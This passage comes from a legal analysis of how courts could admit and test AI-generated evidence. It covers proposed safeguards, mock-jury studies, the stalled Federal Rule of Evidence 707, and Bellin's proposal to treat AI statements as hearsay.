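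Roth proposes safeguards that lawmakers could choose from, rather than excluding risky machines wholesale. Some would apply before a case begins. California already requires technicians to check breath testers periodically against a sample of known strength and to watch a suspect for at least fifteen minutes before the test, which reduces the mouth-alcohol problem. For software, lawmakers could require developers to follow industry standards for writing and testing code. An expert who reviewed the code of the Alcotest 7110, a breath tester that New Jersey used, documented 19,500 errors and believed that nine could affect a reading. A reviewing court did not exclude the results, partly because the expert could not say with reasonable certainty that the errors had produced a false reading, but the New Jersey Supreme Court ordered changes to the program. Roth also suggests that a public committee,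 rather than the developer, should set thresholds such as the one for "inconclusive".

Before trial, the opponent could run the system on other inputs, much as a lawyer asks an expert hypothetical questions. The grey car's driver might give the assistant the same footage with the traffic signal blurred. If it still answered that the light was red, it had probably not relied on the signal. Roth thinks being able to run such tests might matter as much as access to the source code, which for TrueAllele is 170,000 lines long. TrueAllele's maker lets defendants use the program for a limited time, with restrictions and without the code.

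Courts have disagreed about how much access an opponent needs. In *Perma Research v. Singer* (1976), an inventor relied on a proprietary computer simulation, and Singer complained that it had not seen the underlying data and theorems before trial. The Second Circuit thought Singer could cross-examine the inventor's experts well enough without that material. Judge Van Graafeiland, dissenting, refused to treat a computer's product as "the equivalent of Holy Writ" and wanted Singer to have a chance to test the program. A New Jersey court came closer to his position in *State v. Arteaga*. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?*, the court required a police department to disclose the design of its facial recognition system so that the defendant could challenge the evidence.

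US prosecutors must already hand over certain earlier statements by their witnesses, and Roth would extend this duty to machine output. The prosecution might have to disclose every run of a DNA program under different settings, or all ten candidates when a fingerprint database returns ten and an examiner picks one. Such a rule could have helped the British subpostmasters, since Horizon had produced false shortfalls in other branches. But at least two federal appeals courts have refused to treat computer output as a "statement" under the current disclosure statute. In a 1975 tax prosecution, a third declined to order disclosure of the Internal Revenue Service's earlier lists of people who had not filed returns. The defendant wanted to look for mistakes in the lists, but the court thought a defense expert's access to the system was enough.

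At trial, the opponent could impeach the machine (attack its credibility) by showing that it had produced a different answer to the same question or that one side had paid its designer. Judges could warn jurors about a machine's known weaknesses, as they do with accomplice testimony. Roth also suggests requiring corroboration for some machines, perhaps from a second program. Under such a rule, the Hillary prosecution would have ended before trial. The rule would be weaker where both systems had learned from the same data, because they could agree by making the same mistake.

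These safeguards take time and money, and Roth points out that they might also lead jurors to give too much weight to an attack on a machine. For example, a lawyer with a few anecdotes about Google's errors might persuade jurors to disregard an accurate map.

The safeguards also do little when the output never reaches the jury. Police have used facial recognition to identify suspects since 2001, but *Witness-Washing* (2025) found only three appellate decisions that examined it, and none evaluated its reliability. The paper quotes a ruling that describes a computerized identification as a guide for investigators and not ultimately as evidence in court. A jury may then hear only from the people who followed up the lead, even if the machine's mistake put the wrong person on trial.

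### Examining the process instead of the witness

Cheng and Nunn (2019), in *Beyond the Witness*, agree with much of this but would organize the law differently. They argue that trials revolve around witnesses for historical reasons. When an artisan made a chair, a court could sensibly question him to find out whether he had been careless. With a mass-produced chair, the design, the company's policies and its quality checks matter more than any one worker's memory. Cheng and Nunn think much modern evidence resembles the mass-produced chair. They would give litigants wider powers to access and test the process that produced the evidence, and they would adapt the hearsay and confrontation rules to fit.

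This is an attractive way to think about a laboratory, because checking its records and error rates is more likely to reveal a problem than questioning a technician who has forgotten the sample.

But the proposal requires courts to decide whether an item comes from a person or a process. A published response, *Beyond Cross-Examination*, argues that most evidence comes from both. Cheng and Nunn classify a forensic hair analyst's report as the work of a person and a laboratory's DNA profile as the product of a process. Yet the hair analyst follows office protocols, and the DNA analyst decides when to depart from the standard rule for separating real genetic markers from noise. A chemist who certifies a drug test also personally vouches that the instrument was clean and calibrated. If a court treats the whole result as the product of a process, that assurance may go untested.

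*Beyond Cross-Examination* also argues that Cheng and Nunn are too conservative about human witnesses. They would apply the ordinary witness rules to subjective judgments, such as those of a perfume tester who tells fragrances apart by smell. The paper replies that a jury needs to know the tester's error rate. It adds that when an eyewitness has picked a defendant out of a set of photographs, the defendant may learn more from a video of the procedure than from questioning a sincere witness. It would choose safeguards based on what information jurors lack, without first sorting evidence into two categories.

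That seems the better approach for AI statements. The assistant's model is a standardized product, and someone can measure its error rate over thousands of questions. But its reply about the collision also depended on how the driver worded the question and what else he had told it. The wider access to the process that Cheng and Nunn propose would help the grey car's driver test the model, but that driver would also need to see the conversation.

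Roth (2023), in *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law*, traces the reliance on cross-examination to the mid-nineteenth century. Lawyers developed it into an art, and the law concentrated on insincerity, the human failing that questioning is best suited to expose. Earlier evidence law had a broader idea of how to test a claim, and Roth suggests that a right to scrutinize machine evidence might have been easier to defend in 1823 than in 2023. If so, testing the credibility of machines departs less from legal tradition than it seems to.

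### How mock jurors weigh machine evidence

Roth's scheme gives jurors more information and mostly lets them decide how much weight to give a machine's output. Jurors could defer to a machine because it looks objective, or distrust a good one because it is complicated. In *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence*, Roth emphasizes the danger that such tools will appear more reliable than they are. Experiments do not show a general tendency toward either error.

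Rogers and Vanderplas (2023), in *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials*, had 569 US participants read testimony about an attempted robbery. The only link between the defendant and the crime was a comparison of a bullet with a gun. All participants read a firearms examiner's conclusion of a match, an exclusion or an inconclusive result. For 259 of them, the examiner also reported a supporting score from a bullet-matching algorithm, and one of the algorithm's developers explained how it worked and what its limits were. Participants in every condition rated reliability and credibility so close to the top of the scale that the experiment had little chance of detecting an effect of the algorithm.

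Jurors may also fail to respond to the size of a number. Rogers and Vanderplas describe a 2018 experiment by Brandon Garrett and colleagues on software that expresses the strength of a fingerprint match as a likelihood ratio. Mock jurors were not significantly more likely to think that the defendant had left the print when the ratio was 100,000 than when it was 10. This is a problem for Roth's approach, because an opponent could use access to a program to prove that its match statistic was a thousand times too high, and the jury might still give the evidence the same weight.

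More recent studies compare AI with human authority. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* (2025) reports two experiments in Japan, with 1,735 and 1,731 participants. Participants read murder cases, saw conflicting sentencing recommendations from a judge and an AI system, and then chose a sentence. According to a later reanalysis, *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment* (2026), mitigating circumstances changed the sentences they chose, but switching which recommendation came from the judge and which from the AI made no significant difference. The recommendations were advice about a sentence rather than evidence about what happened, so the result applies only indirectly to a DNA match or the assistant's reply.

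Reactions to AI also vary with the setting and the juror. In *Hypothetical Courtroom* (2026), a student study, participants read one of four mock-trial vignettes and were less confident in an expert witness when they learned that the expert had used AI. In *AI and Eyewitness Testimony*, 1,010 people judged the accuracy of eyewitness identifications. People tend to doubt a confident witness who cites a feature ("I remember his eyes") more than one who only reports recognition. AI assistance removed this bias, but only among participants who regarded the AI as very useful.

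Familiarity may matter as much as whether a machine is involved. Garrett, Crozier and Grady (2020), in *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence*, surveyed 897 mock jurors about fingerprint comparison and a novel voice-comparison technique. The odds of a guilty decision were about seven times as high with fingerprints as with voice comparison. If people react to AI the same way, their caution could fade as they get used to it, whether or not the systems improve.

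The evidence on warnings comes mainly from studies of testimony by human fingerprint examiners. Mock jurors give a match less weight when the examiner admits that an error is possible, and it makes little difference which side's lawyer draws out the admission. But the admission has less effect when jurors also hear an explanation of how examiners compare prints. A developer's account of how an AI system works might reassure jurors in the same way, even if it was meant to help them find the system's faults.

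Opposing experts look more promising than cross-examination. *Battling to a draw* (Mitchell and Garrett, 2021) tested them in a mock robbery trial with 1,716 jury-eligible adults. Some participants saw no fingerprint evidence, and others saw an unopposed prosecution expert. The rest also saw a defense expert, who explained the general risk of error, testified that the print was unsuitable for comparison, or excluded the defendant as its source (CSAFE, 2025). The study found that a defense expert could neutralize the prosecution's fingerprint evidence. CSAFE, a forensic-statistics research center, concludes that rebuttal testimony could teach jurors about the limits of such evidence more effectively and reliably than cross-examination.

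If that result carries over to AI, letting juries weigh the evidence is reasonable only when the opposing side can bring an expert who has examined the system. A defense fingerprint expert can look at the same two prints as the prosecution's expert, but an expert challenging the assistant's reply needs the footage, the conversation and a working copy of the version that gave the answer. The assistant's maker may have replaced that version before trial.

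## The view that AI output should meet the standard for expert evidence

Jurors are poorly placed to test an AI system, so some lawyers want a judge to test it before the jury hears its conclusions. Courts already do this with expert witnesses. An accident investigator who wants to tell a jury how fast a car was going must first satisfy the judge that the method behind the estimate is sound. On this view, a party who offers an AI system's conclusion should have to do the same, because the conclusion takes the place of an expert's opinion. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D Fellows Jr on Proposed FRE 707* gives this reason for supporting a new federal rule.

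The proposed rule, Federal Rule of Evidence 707, is not close to taking effect and may never do so, but the drafts and the arguments over them show in some detail what a party would have to do under this view.

### The gap in Rule 702

If an expert relies on AI to reach an opinion, Rule 702 lets the judge examine the AI along with the rest of the expert's method. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules gives the example of a machine-learning program that measures how similar two works of art are. An art historian who used the program's score to testify that one painting copied another would have to show that the program was reliable.

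A party can try to avoid this by leaving the historian out. An office assistant who ran the program without knowing how it works could present the score instead. The party might not even need a witness, because Rule 902(13) allows a written certificate to authenticate a computer's output. Rule 702 does not clearly apply in either situation, since no expert testifies. Authenticating the score takes much less proof than Rule 702 would require if the historian testified, so a party may face an easier test by calling a less knowledgeable witness.

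The committee decided not to close the gap by amending Rule 702. The rule had been amended recently, in 2023, and a passage about machines would have been out of place in a rule that covers experts of every kind.

The committee also thought that hearsay law probably could not address the problem. It reasoned in its May 2026 report that the solution to hearsay is cross-examination and that nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Stated that briefly, the argument is weak, because nobody can cross-examine a dead witness either, and the hearsay rule responds by excluding what the dead witness said unless an exception applies. A better version of the argument is that the hearsay rule gives parties a reason to bring the speaker to court, but an AI process cannot take the stand. Excluding its output would then keep out reliable and unreliable output alike, while a reliability test at least gives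 the judge a way to tell them apart.

### The draft of August 2025

The committee's first published draft covered "machine-generated" evidence that a party offered without an expert witness and that would have fallen under Rule 702 if a witness had testified to it. This evidence had to meet Rule 702's four conditions on helpfulness, data, methods and application. The draft exempted "simple scientific instruments".

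Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* repeats the committee's example of a malpractice case in which an AI diagnostic report concludes that a doctor missed a diagnosis. Under the draft, the patient's lawyer could present the report to the jury only after showing the judge that the system had enough information about the patient, that its method of analyzing such information was reliable, and that it had worked reliably on this patient. A physician who gave the same opinion in court would have to meet the same conditions.

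The collision case is harder, because nobody needs expertise to testify that a traffic light was red. If the AI assistant's reply came from a camera frame that showed the signal, its nearest human equivalent is a bystander, and Rule 707 arguably would not apply. If the assistant inferred the color of the light from the movement of the cross traffic, the nearest equivalent is an accident investigator, and the rule would apply. The wording of the reply would not reveal which method the assistant had used, so a judge would have to find that out before deciding whether the rule applied. The committee's example of face recognition suggests that it would look to the method and not the kind of fact, since people also recognize faces without training.

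The committee voted 8–1 to publish the draft rule, with the Justice Department dissenting. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule*, some members who voted for publication did not necessarily support the text and wanted to hear other people's views. The committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman, said, "We don't know whether this should be ultimately approved".

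### What the commenters said

The committee held hearings on January 15 and 29, 2026, and received 59 written comments by the February deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with revisions, and 27 opposed it. Five witnesses testified at the first hearing, and Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers' Scrutiny* (2026) describes the lawyers there as skeptical of the draft.

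Commenters disagreed partly about whether courts had a problem to solve. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Others thought the committee should wait and see how AI developed.

The committee's only survey data concerned a related problem, deepfakes, which are forgeries made with AI. Of 931 federal judges who answered a Federal Judicial Center survey, 15 had dealt with a claim that evidence was a deepfake. A separate draft, Rule 901(c), covers such forgeries. Rene Valladares, the federal public defender on the committee, wanted that draft published so that the courts could get ahead of the problem, but the Justice Department thought it was not ready. The survey does not show how often parties openly offer an AI system's conclusion without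 an expert.

Other critics feared that Rule 707 would make matters worse. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a public-interest law firm that promotes free enterprise and limited government, applauded the rule's goals but urged the committee to reject it, expecting the text to encourage parties to introduce unreliable evidence. Commenters repeatedly objected that a rule about AI evidence "without an expert" would open a path for such evidence. Roth, who testified at the second hearing, replied in a comment letter that "the status quo already allows this" (quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*).

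Roth is right about the law. A party can already offer AI output through a certificate or an uninformed witness, and a rule that adds conditions cannot make that legally easier. But the critics may be right about how lawyers and judges would behave. A lawyer who now hires an expert out of caution might read Rule 707 as permission to save the expert's fee, and a judge who would now refuse AI output without an expert might feel obliged to consider it.

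The draft's wording also drew complaints. Read literally, "machine-generated" covers emails, faxes and data copied from a phone. Commenters also found it hard to tell which scientific instruments counted as simple. Roth suggested "computer-generated conclusions", which would leave out a fax but include a match statistic from a DNA program.

One objection to borrowing Rule 702's conditions at all, made in written testimony in the hearing packet of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), is that judges would have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into terms that fit models and algorithms. The objection has some force, since "sufficient facts or data" in the malpractice case might refer to this patient's scans or to the thousands of scans from which the system learned. But the committee's reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, saw a worse problem with writing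 separate standards for machines. The same program would face one test when an expert relied on it and another when no expert did, and a judge would have to apply both tests in a case involving both uses. It seems better to keep one standard and explain what it means for a machine.

### The revised draft of May 2026

Capra brought three redrafts to the committee's meeting on May 7, 2026. Members preferred a compromise on the most disputed point, whether AI output should ever reach a jury without an expert vouching for the system. Some commenters wanted to always require an expert. Others thought unbiased validation tests could be enough, or that AI might one day become "self-validating", which would make a strict requirement obsolete.

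Clause (a) of the preferred draft keeps the substance of the 2025 version but lists the four conditions instead of referring to Rule 702. The party offering the evidence must establish each one.

Under the compromise in clause (b), the proponent must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In "exceptional circumstances" the judge may accept other proof about the data, methods and application. In its explanatory note, the committee gives convincing validation tests and objective studies showing a low error rate as examples, but warns that a party will ordinarily find the standards impossible to meet without an expert. This largely answers the critics who feared that parties could avoid using experts.

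Clause (c) requires reasonable notice to the other side. The 2025 version had left notice to the explanatory note, partly because of concerns from the Justice Department. The new clause sets no number of days and requires only enough warning for the opponent to have a fair chance to respond. In the collision case, the grey car's driver would need that time to find an expert and to ask for the footage, the conversation and a copy of the assistant's software before its maker replaced the version that gave the reply.

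Clause (d) exempts facts of which a court may take judicial notice, as Judge Kozinski's court did in the Google Earth case.

Clause (e) defines "artificial intelligence", which replaces the term "machine-generated". The definition comes from a 2020 Act of Congress and covers machine-based systems that "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" to pursue objectives that people set. The committee also dropped the exemption for simple scientific instruments.

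The new term solves the problem of faxes and emails but may exclude too much. Horizon's calculation of what a Post Office branch should hold is hard to describe as a prediction, a recommendation or a decision, so software like Horizon would probably fall outside the rule. Roth's phrase would probably have covered it. The British Ministry of Justice, which had Horizon in mind, drew its own line to include accounting programs. An opponent needs to test a program when it can be wrong in ways that nobody can see from the output, and ordinary software can fail like that too.

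### What the judge would examine

Under the committee's note, a judge would usually also consider whether the assistant had learned from data that represented junctions like this one, and whether anyone had validated it in similar conditions. If the crash happened at night in the rain, tests in dry daylight might not be enough. The judge would also look at what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the reply.

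The judge would also consider whether independent evaluators had tested the system and whether they and the opponent had real access to it, for instance through research licenses. The opponent should receive information about how and why the process works, comparable to what a human expert would have to disclose. Roth, too, wants opponents to have access, but would give them a right to test the machine. Here, a lack of access would only count against the proponent when the judge decides whether to admit the output.

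The note treats systems that nobody can explain as a special problem. If the proponent cannot explain the process, the judge should usually find that the proponent has not shown the method to be reliable. But the committee made an exception under which an expert may describe how the developers trained the system and use validation studies to show that its error rate is low.

The committee probably could not have avoided this exception, because without it the rule would exclude many accurate systems whose workings nobody can trace step by step. But the exception weakens the condition that the output reflect a reliable application of the method to the facts of the case. A validation study measures how often a system errs across many cases. In the invented example based on Horizon, very accurate software was still wrong about half of the people it led investigators to accuse. A judge who looked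 only at the error rate would have admitted the software's output against all of them. Validation in circumstances close to those of the case would reduce this danger if "circumstances" included how investigators had selected the result, but the note does not address that.

The proposal would at least end the reliance on authentication that allowed weak proof in some of the cases on instrument readings. According to the note, satisfying Rule 901(b)(9), the provision on processes and systems, would no longer be enough to admit AI output that the new rule covers. Output that meets the stricter standard would automatically satisfy the authentication rule.

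### Where the proposal stands

In May 2026 the committee agreed that the revised text would need a new round of public comment, but it did not ask for one. Judge James Dever, who chairs the Standing Committee above it, suggested that people who knew the technology examine the draft first. The committee planned a small conference for its fall meeting, where AI experts would discuss how the systems work and what terms a rule should use, and civil and criminal trial lawyers would describe what they were seeing in court.

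That meeting was scheduled for October 15 in Boston, according to PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026). Participants were to consider whether Rule 707 and the deepfake draft were necessary at all, and how to word them. Law360's undated *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. It attributes the trouble to worries about burdens on litigators, the slowness of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI.

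Rule 707 could not take effect soon, whatever the committee concluded in Boston. The Standing Committee must approve a draft before the public can comment on it, and the final text must then go through the Judicial Conference, the Supreme Court and Congress. Furman told members in May that a draft published in the summer of 2026 could not take effect before December 1, 2028. The committee published no draft that summer, so Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put any version of the rule more than three years away. The earliest date would then be December 2029, about six years after the committee began studying AI.

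Waiting has an advantage, because a definition written in 2023 might already look dated. But in the meantime parties can keep offering AI output without experts, and the delay also affects state courts. Furman pointed out that problems with AI evidence may be more common there, for example in family cases, and that states use the federal rules as a model. For now, a state that wants to regulate AI output has only an unfinished federal draft to copy.

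Ontario is drafting its own rules without waiting for Washington. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reported on November 3 that the province's Civil Rules Committee had draft rules covering both AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, with the text due that month. The American committee has kept the two subjects in separate drafts because they call for different inquiries. A deepfake requires the judge to decide whether a recording is what it purports to be, whereas both sides may agree that the assistant produced its reply and still disagree about whether the light was red.

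### What the jury would hear

The main weakness of the May 2026 draft is that a jury could hear AI output without an expert to explain it. Clause (b) ordinarily requires an expert to establish that the output is admissible, but the committee's note accepts that the proponent could then present it at trial without one. The blue car's driver could bring an engineer to a hearing before the judge, get the assistant's reply admitted, and then present it to the jury without the engineer, even though the driver cannot explain it.

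The committee acknowledged that the inability to cross-examine was "a concern". It suggested that opponents could introduce reports, data or their own expert, or show that the system had produced contradictory output, much as Rule 806 lets a party attack the credibility of an absent declarant. It also advised judges to consider telling jurors that machines make mistakes and that jurors should not assume output is reliable just because a machine produced it. LCJ raised the same point in its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, sent before the October conference, asking whether anyone could meaningfully test admitted AI evidence at trial without a sponsoring expert to cross-examine.

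The experiments on fingerprint evidence suggest that an opposing expert helps jurors more than a general warning about error does. If the same is true of AI, opponents who can afford an expert would be fairly well protected, but the rest would have to depend mostly on the judge's warning.

Rule 702 was designed for witnesses who come to court. The judge keeps out unsound methods, and the opponent can then question the expert in front of the jury about whether a sound method went wrong this time. Rule 707 would extend the judge's screening to AI output without guaranteeing the opponent an expert to question. The committee could partly fix this by requiring the expert who satisfied the judge to testify at trial whenever the opponent asked. This would work well for a program whose steps an engineer can retrace. If a system was admitted on its low error rate because nobody could explain it, the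 engineer could tell the jury how the developers had trained it and how often it had been wrong in tests, but not why it had answered that the grey car entered on red.

Requiring an expert would also burden some parties who offer AI evidence more than others. A police department that buys a face-recognition system can require the supplier to testify as a term of the contract. The blue car's driver cannot require this of the company that made his assistant, and an independent expert may cost more than the repairs to his car. The rule would probably keep most chatbot answers out of court. That seems right when nobody has tested the chatbot on the kind of question at issue, but it would also exclude accurate answers offered by litigants who cannot afford an expert.

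## The view that AI statements should count as hearsay

If the bystander at the junction had told the blue car's driver that the light was red, the hearsay rule would normally stop him from repeating her words in court to prove that it was red. The rule does not stop him from repeating the same words from his AI assistant, because the assistant is not a person. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, proposes widening the definition of hearsay to cover statements by AI. The federal rules committee doubted that hearsay law could deal with machines, but its own solution, Rule 707, has stalled.

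Lawyers increasingly offer chatbots' answers as evidence, but as of early December 2026 no published American ruling seems to have decided whether such answers are hearsay. The closest rulings concern expert witnesses, chat logs and a video of a dead man.

### Chatbots behind expert witnesses

*Matter of Weber* (2024) was a case in the trusts and estates court of Saratoga County, New York. An expert calculated how much a trust had lost because its trustee kept a holiday property in the Bahamas instead of selling it. He checked his figures with Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot. At the hearing he could not remember what he had typed, name the sources Copilot had used or explain how it worked.

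Judge Jonathan Schopf asked Copilot what $250,000 invested in a particular fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth in January 2021. Copilot gave a different answer on each of three court computers, ranging from about $948,000 to a little over $951,000. The answers differed by only about 0.3 percent, but Schopf thought any variation cast doubt on the tool. He also asked whether its calculations were reliable enough for court, and Copilot replied that legal calculations had to "meet strict standards", according to ABA Journal's *When queried by judge, chatbot had less faith in its output*. Schopf held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before they offer it, and that a court should then hold a hearing on whether experts generally accept the method.

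His ruling was based on reliability and did not address hearsay. Repeating the calculation was a good test, but asking Copilot about itself was a poor one, because the answer came from the same system whose output was in doubt. If AI statements were hearsay, a party who wanted to prove Copilot unreliable by quoting its cautious reply would need an exception to the rule.

Other courts have also looked mainly at how much an expert relied on the chatbot. In a product liability case about an axe, a federal court in New York allowed an expert to testify although he had asked ChatGPT how to attach an axe's head to its handle. Winston & Strawn's *EDNY Allows Expert's Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design* explains that he had already finished his report, based on decades of engineering experience, and used the chatbot only to confirm it.

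An expert for the manufacturer 3M went much further. Victims of a 2020 explosion at Watson Grinding, a Houston factory, were suing 3M, and their lawyers said in 2026 that ChatGPT had written more than 80 percent of his report, according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*. Koebler (2026), in *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault*, quotes one of the prompts that became part of the case, in which the expert requested "an exceptional expert witness report". In another, he told ChatGPT to show that 3M bore no fault. The plaintiffs could read the prompts and question the expert who wrote them, so they didn't need a hearsay objection to expose the problem.

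*Malia LLC v. State Farm* (2025), a dispute over storm damage, came closer to a hearsay ruling. The insurer relied on a wind report that a system had produced from storm models, AI, radar data and observations, and the policyholder objected that the report was hearsay. internetcases' *Can generative AI turn hearsay into admissible evidence?* (2025) suggests that the case could support an argument that some AI output is not hearsay, and that the answer will probably depend on how closely the output is tied to what people have asserted. A chatbot that restates a witness's email would be repeating hearsay, whereas output generated only from statistical patterns might not be hearsay. But the wind report was much more like a measurement than a conversation, so the case gives little indication of how a court would treat the assistant's reply.

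### Chat logs and the chatbot's half of the conversation

Prosecutors already use chat logs, mostly for what the user typed. A party's own words are not hearsay when the other side offers them against that party, so courts readily admit a defendant's prompts. They usually admit the chatbot's replies too, as context to help jurors understand the user and not as proof of anything the chatbot said.

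In a Florida murder case described by ABC 17 News, for example, prosecutors alleged in an affidavit that Hisham Abugharbieh asked ChatGPT what would happen to a person put in a garbage bag and thrown in a dumpster. ChatGPT replied that this sounded dangerous, and he allegedly typed, "How would they find out." The prosecution needs the reply only to make sense of that question, not to prove that what he described was dangerous.

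Prosecutors accuse Jonathan Rinderknecht of starting the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles. At his June 2026 trial, a federal agent told jurors that he had asked ChatGPT for pictures of a burning city and cursed at it when it replied that they were too violent, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Pushed Back on LA Fire Suspect's Vision of Burning City* (2026). The cursing may be revealing whether or not ChatGPT was right about the pictures.

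A chatbot's words can also matter because someone acted on them. Alston & Bird's *Your AI Chats May Be Used Against You* describes a March 2026 decision in which the Delaware Court of Chancery found that the chief executive of Krafton, a South Korean game publisher, had followed ChatGPT's guidance in breaching a $500 million agreement to buy another studio. The sellers could offer that guidance to show what the chief executive intended, whether or not it was good business advice.

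Treating a chatbot's replies as hearsay would limit how jurors could use them, though a party could still offer them for purposes other than proving that they are true. Suppose a defendant asks a chatbot about poisons and it answers, "You seem to be planning to hurt your wife." A prosecutor might offer the answer as context for the defendant's next message, but the jury might take it as evidence that he was planning to hurt her. If AI statements counted as hearsay, the defense could demand an instruction against that second use. Under the present definition, the defense can object that the answer is unfairly prejudicial, but it cannot use hearsay law to restrict the jury to the permitted use.

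Reported rulings on chat logs have mostly concerned secrecy. A defendant named Heppner had discussed his defense with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, and FBI agents seized 31 documents of the conversations. Jones Day's *Defendant's Communications with Generative AI Are Not Privileged* (2026) reports that a court refused in February 2026 to protect them. The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026) describes a civil suit in which a New York judge, Rhonda Fischer, by contrast, blocked a subpoena that June for a user's ChatGPT records, which she regarded as preparation for litigation. Neither judge had to decide whether anything the chatbot had written could prove a fact.

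### Whose statement an AI likeness makes

*State v. Horcasitas* (2026), an Arizona appeal, raised the question of who made a statement, which has to be answered before any hearsay rule can apply. Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road rage confrontation in 2021, and a jury convicted him of manslaughter. At the sentencing, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which an AI likeness of her brother, with an imitation of his voice, addressed Horcasitas and forgave him. Wales had written the words herself, as she told Gault (2026) in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*.

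The likeness began by saying that AI had recreated Pelkey from his picture and voice, and it called the video "a true representation" of who he had been. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) quotes the sentencing judge, Todd Lang, as saying "I loved that AI" and calling the forgiveness genuine. Lang imposed ten and a half years, although the prosecution had asked for nine and the defense for seven.

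On September 30, 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but set aside the sentence. It attributed the words in the video to the sister, saying that the video presented thoughts "from the imaginings of the victim's sister" as the victim's own. The state argued that the video was reliable because Wales had been close to her brother and believed he would have said these things. The state and the family also argued that the video was clearly credited as the sister's work, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026). The judges answered that no disclaimer could cure the error. In their view, the likeness "erases the interpretive distance" between what a family believes a dead man would have said and what he said.

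Horcasitas had not objected at the sentencing, so he had to show an error serious enough to make the proceeding fundamentally unfair. The court found such an error, though it could not tell exactly how much the video had affected the sentence. It did not object to the real footage of Pelkey in the same video. Brown (2026), in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair*, calls the fault an "attribution problem", which seems right. Wales told Gault that she is ready to read the same script aloud at the new hearing, which would let the judge hear the same sentiments from the person who holds them.

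Hearsay law did not decide the appeal, because Arizona judges may consider reliable hearsay at sentencing, but the reasoning still matters for anyone who would extend the hearsay rule to AI. The likeness was a conduit in Roth's sense, even though its face and voice made the words more persuasive. If a party offered such a video at a trial, the judge should treat Wales as the declarant and ask how she could know whether her brother forgave his killer. If the rule were amended to make the AI the declarant of any words an AI system produced, Wales could avoid that question.

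The case would have been harder if Wales had asked a chatbot to write what her brother would have said. Then no person would have composed the statement, although she would have chosen to play it. At a trial, that choice might make the statement hers, but she could not tell a lawyer why the likeness had used a particular phrase.

### Bellin's proposal

Bellin makes this proposal in *Evidence Law's AI Problem and the Hearsay Solution*, forthcoming in the Harvard Law Review. In October, Legal Theory Blog published the abstract in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). Bellin thinks American evidence law is mostly ready for AI. Experts must already show that the AI tools they rely on are reliable, and judges already have ways to detect forgeries. *Weber* and the 3M case support the point about experts.

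The problem arises when the witness is not an expert. Bellin's example is a victim or police officer who testifies that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator. No rule directly bars this. A witness needs personal knowledge, but the officer knows what appeared on the screen. The limits on lay opinion apply to the witness's own opinions, and this one came from ChatGPT. Authentication requires little, as the instrument cases show. A judge could exclude the testimony because the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value, and most judges probably would, but exclusion is discretionary and the rule favors admission when the balance is close.

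If the officer instead said that a neighbor had named the defendant, the hearsay rule would apply. Bellin describes people as "the most complex machines of all" and points out that evidence law already has a system for handling what they say out of court. Extending the definition of hearsay to AI would bring ChatGPT's conclusion into that system. The change would exclude many AI statements, but Bellin stresses that it would not exclude all of them, because hearsay law has many exceptions and exclusions.

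In practice, Bellin's approach would mainly shift the burden to the blue car's driver, who would have to find a reason to let the assistant's reply in, whereas now the grey car's driver has to find a reason to keep it out. The blue car's driver would have to persuade the judge that the reply more likely than not met the conditions of a hearsay exception. That burden suits a statement that takes almost no effort to produce, because he could put the same question to five chatbots and bring the jury the answer he liked best.

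Amending the hearsay rule to cover AI would take more than replacing "person" with "person or AI system". A lawyer could still argue that a chatbot's output falls outside the rule because a chatbot does not intend to assert anything. An amendment would have to define a machine's statement without mentioning intention, perhaps as output that a reasonable reader would understand as a factual claim. It would also need to define AI, which the committee found difficult when it drafted Rule 707. A loose definition would make the labelled tack in the Google Earth case hearsay and open road maps to the same objection.

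### Sorting the assistant's reply

Bellin claims that the hearsay framework is "surprisingly well-suited" to separating the AI evidence that courts should admit from the rest. Applying the individual federal exceptions to the collision case tests that claim, though Bellin's abstract does not include this test. The test assumes an amendment that lets courts treat an AI system as a declarant.

The exception for business records would apply most often. It admits a record that an organization made at about the time of the event, from information supplied by someone with knowledge, as a regular practice in its ordinary activity. The opponent can block the record by showing that its source or the way it was made is untrustworthy. If the assistant's maker keeps an automatic log of every signal its cars detect and uses the log to maintain the fleet, an entry reading "red" at the moment of the crash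 would have a good chance of qualifying.

The assistant's reply to the driver would not count as a business record, because it came after the crash, in answer to a question from a man who wanted to know whom to blame. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a railroad offered a statement that its train driver, who had since died, had given after a crash at a level crossing. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to treat the statement as a business record because its main use was in litigation, not in running a railroad. The same reasoning would apply to an AI incident summary that an insurer orders after a claim.

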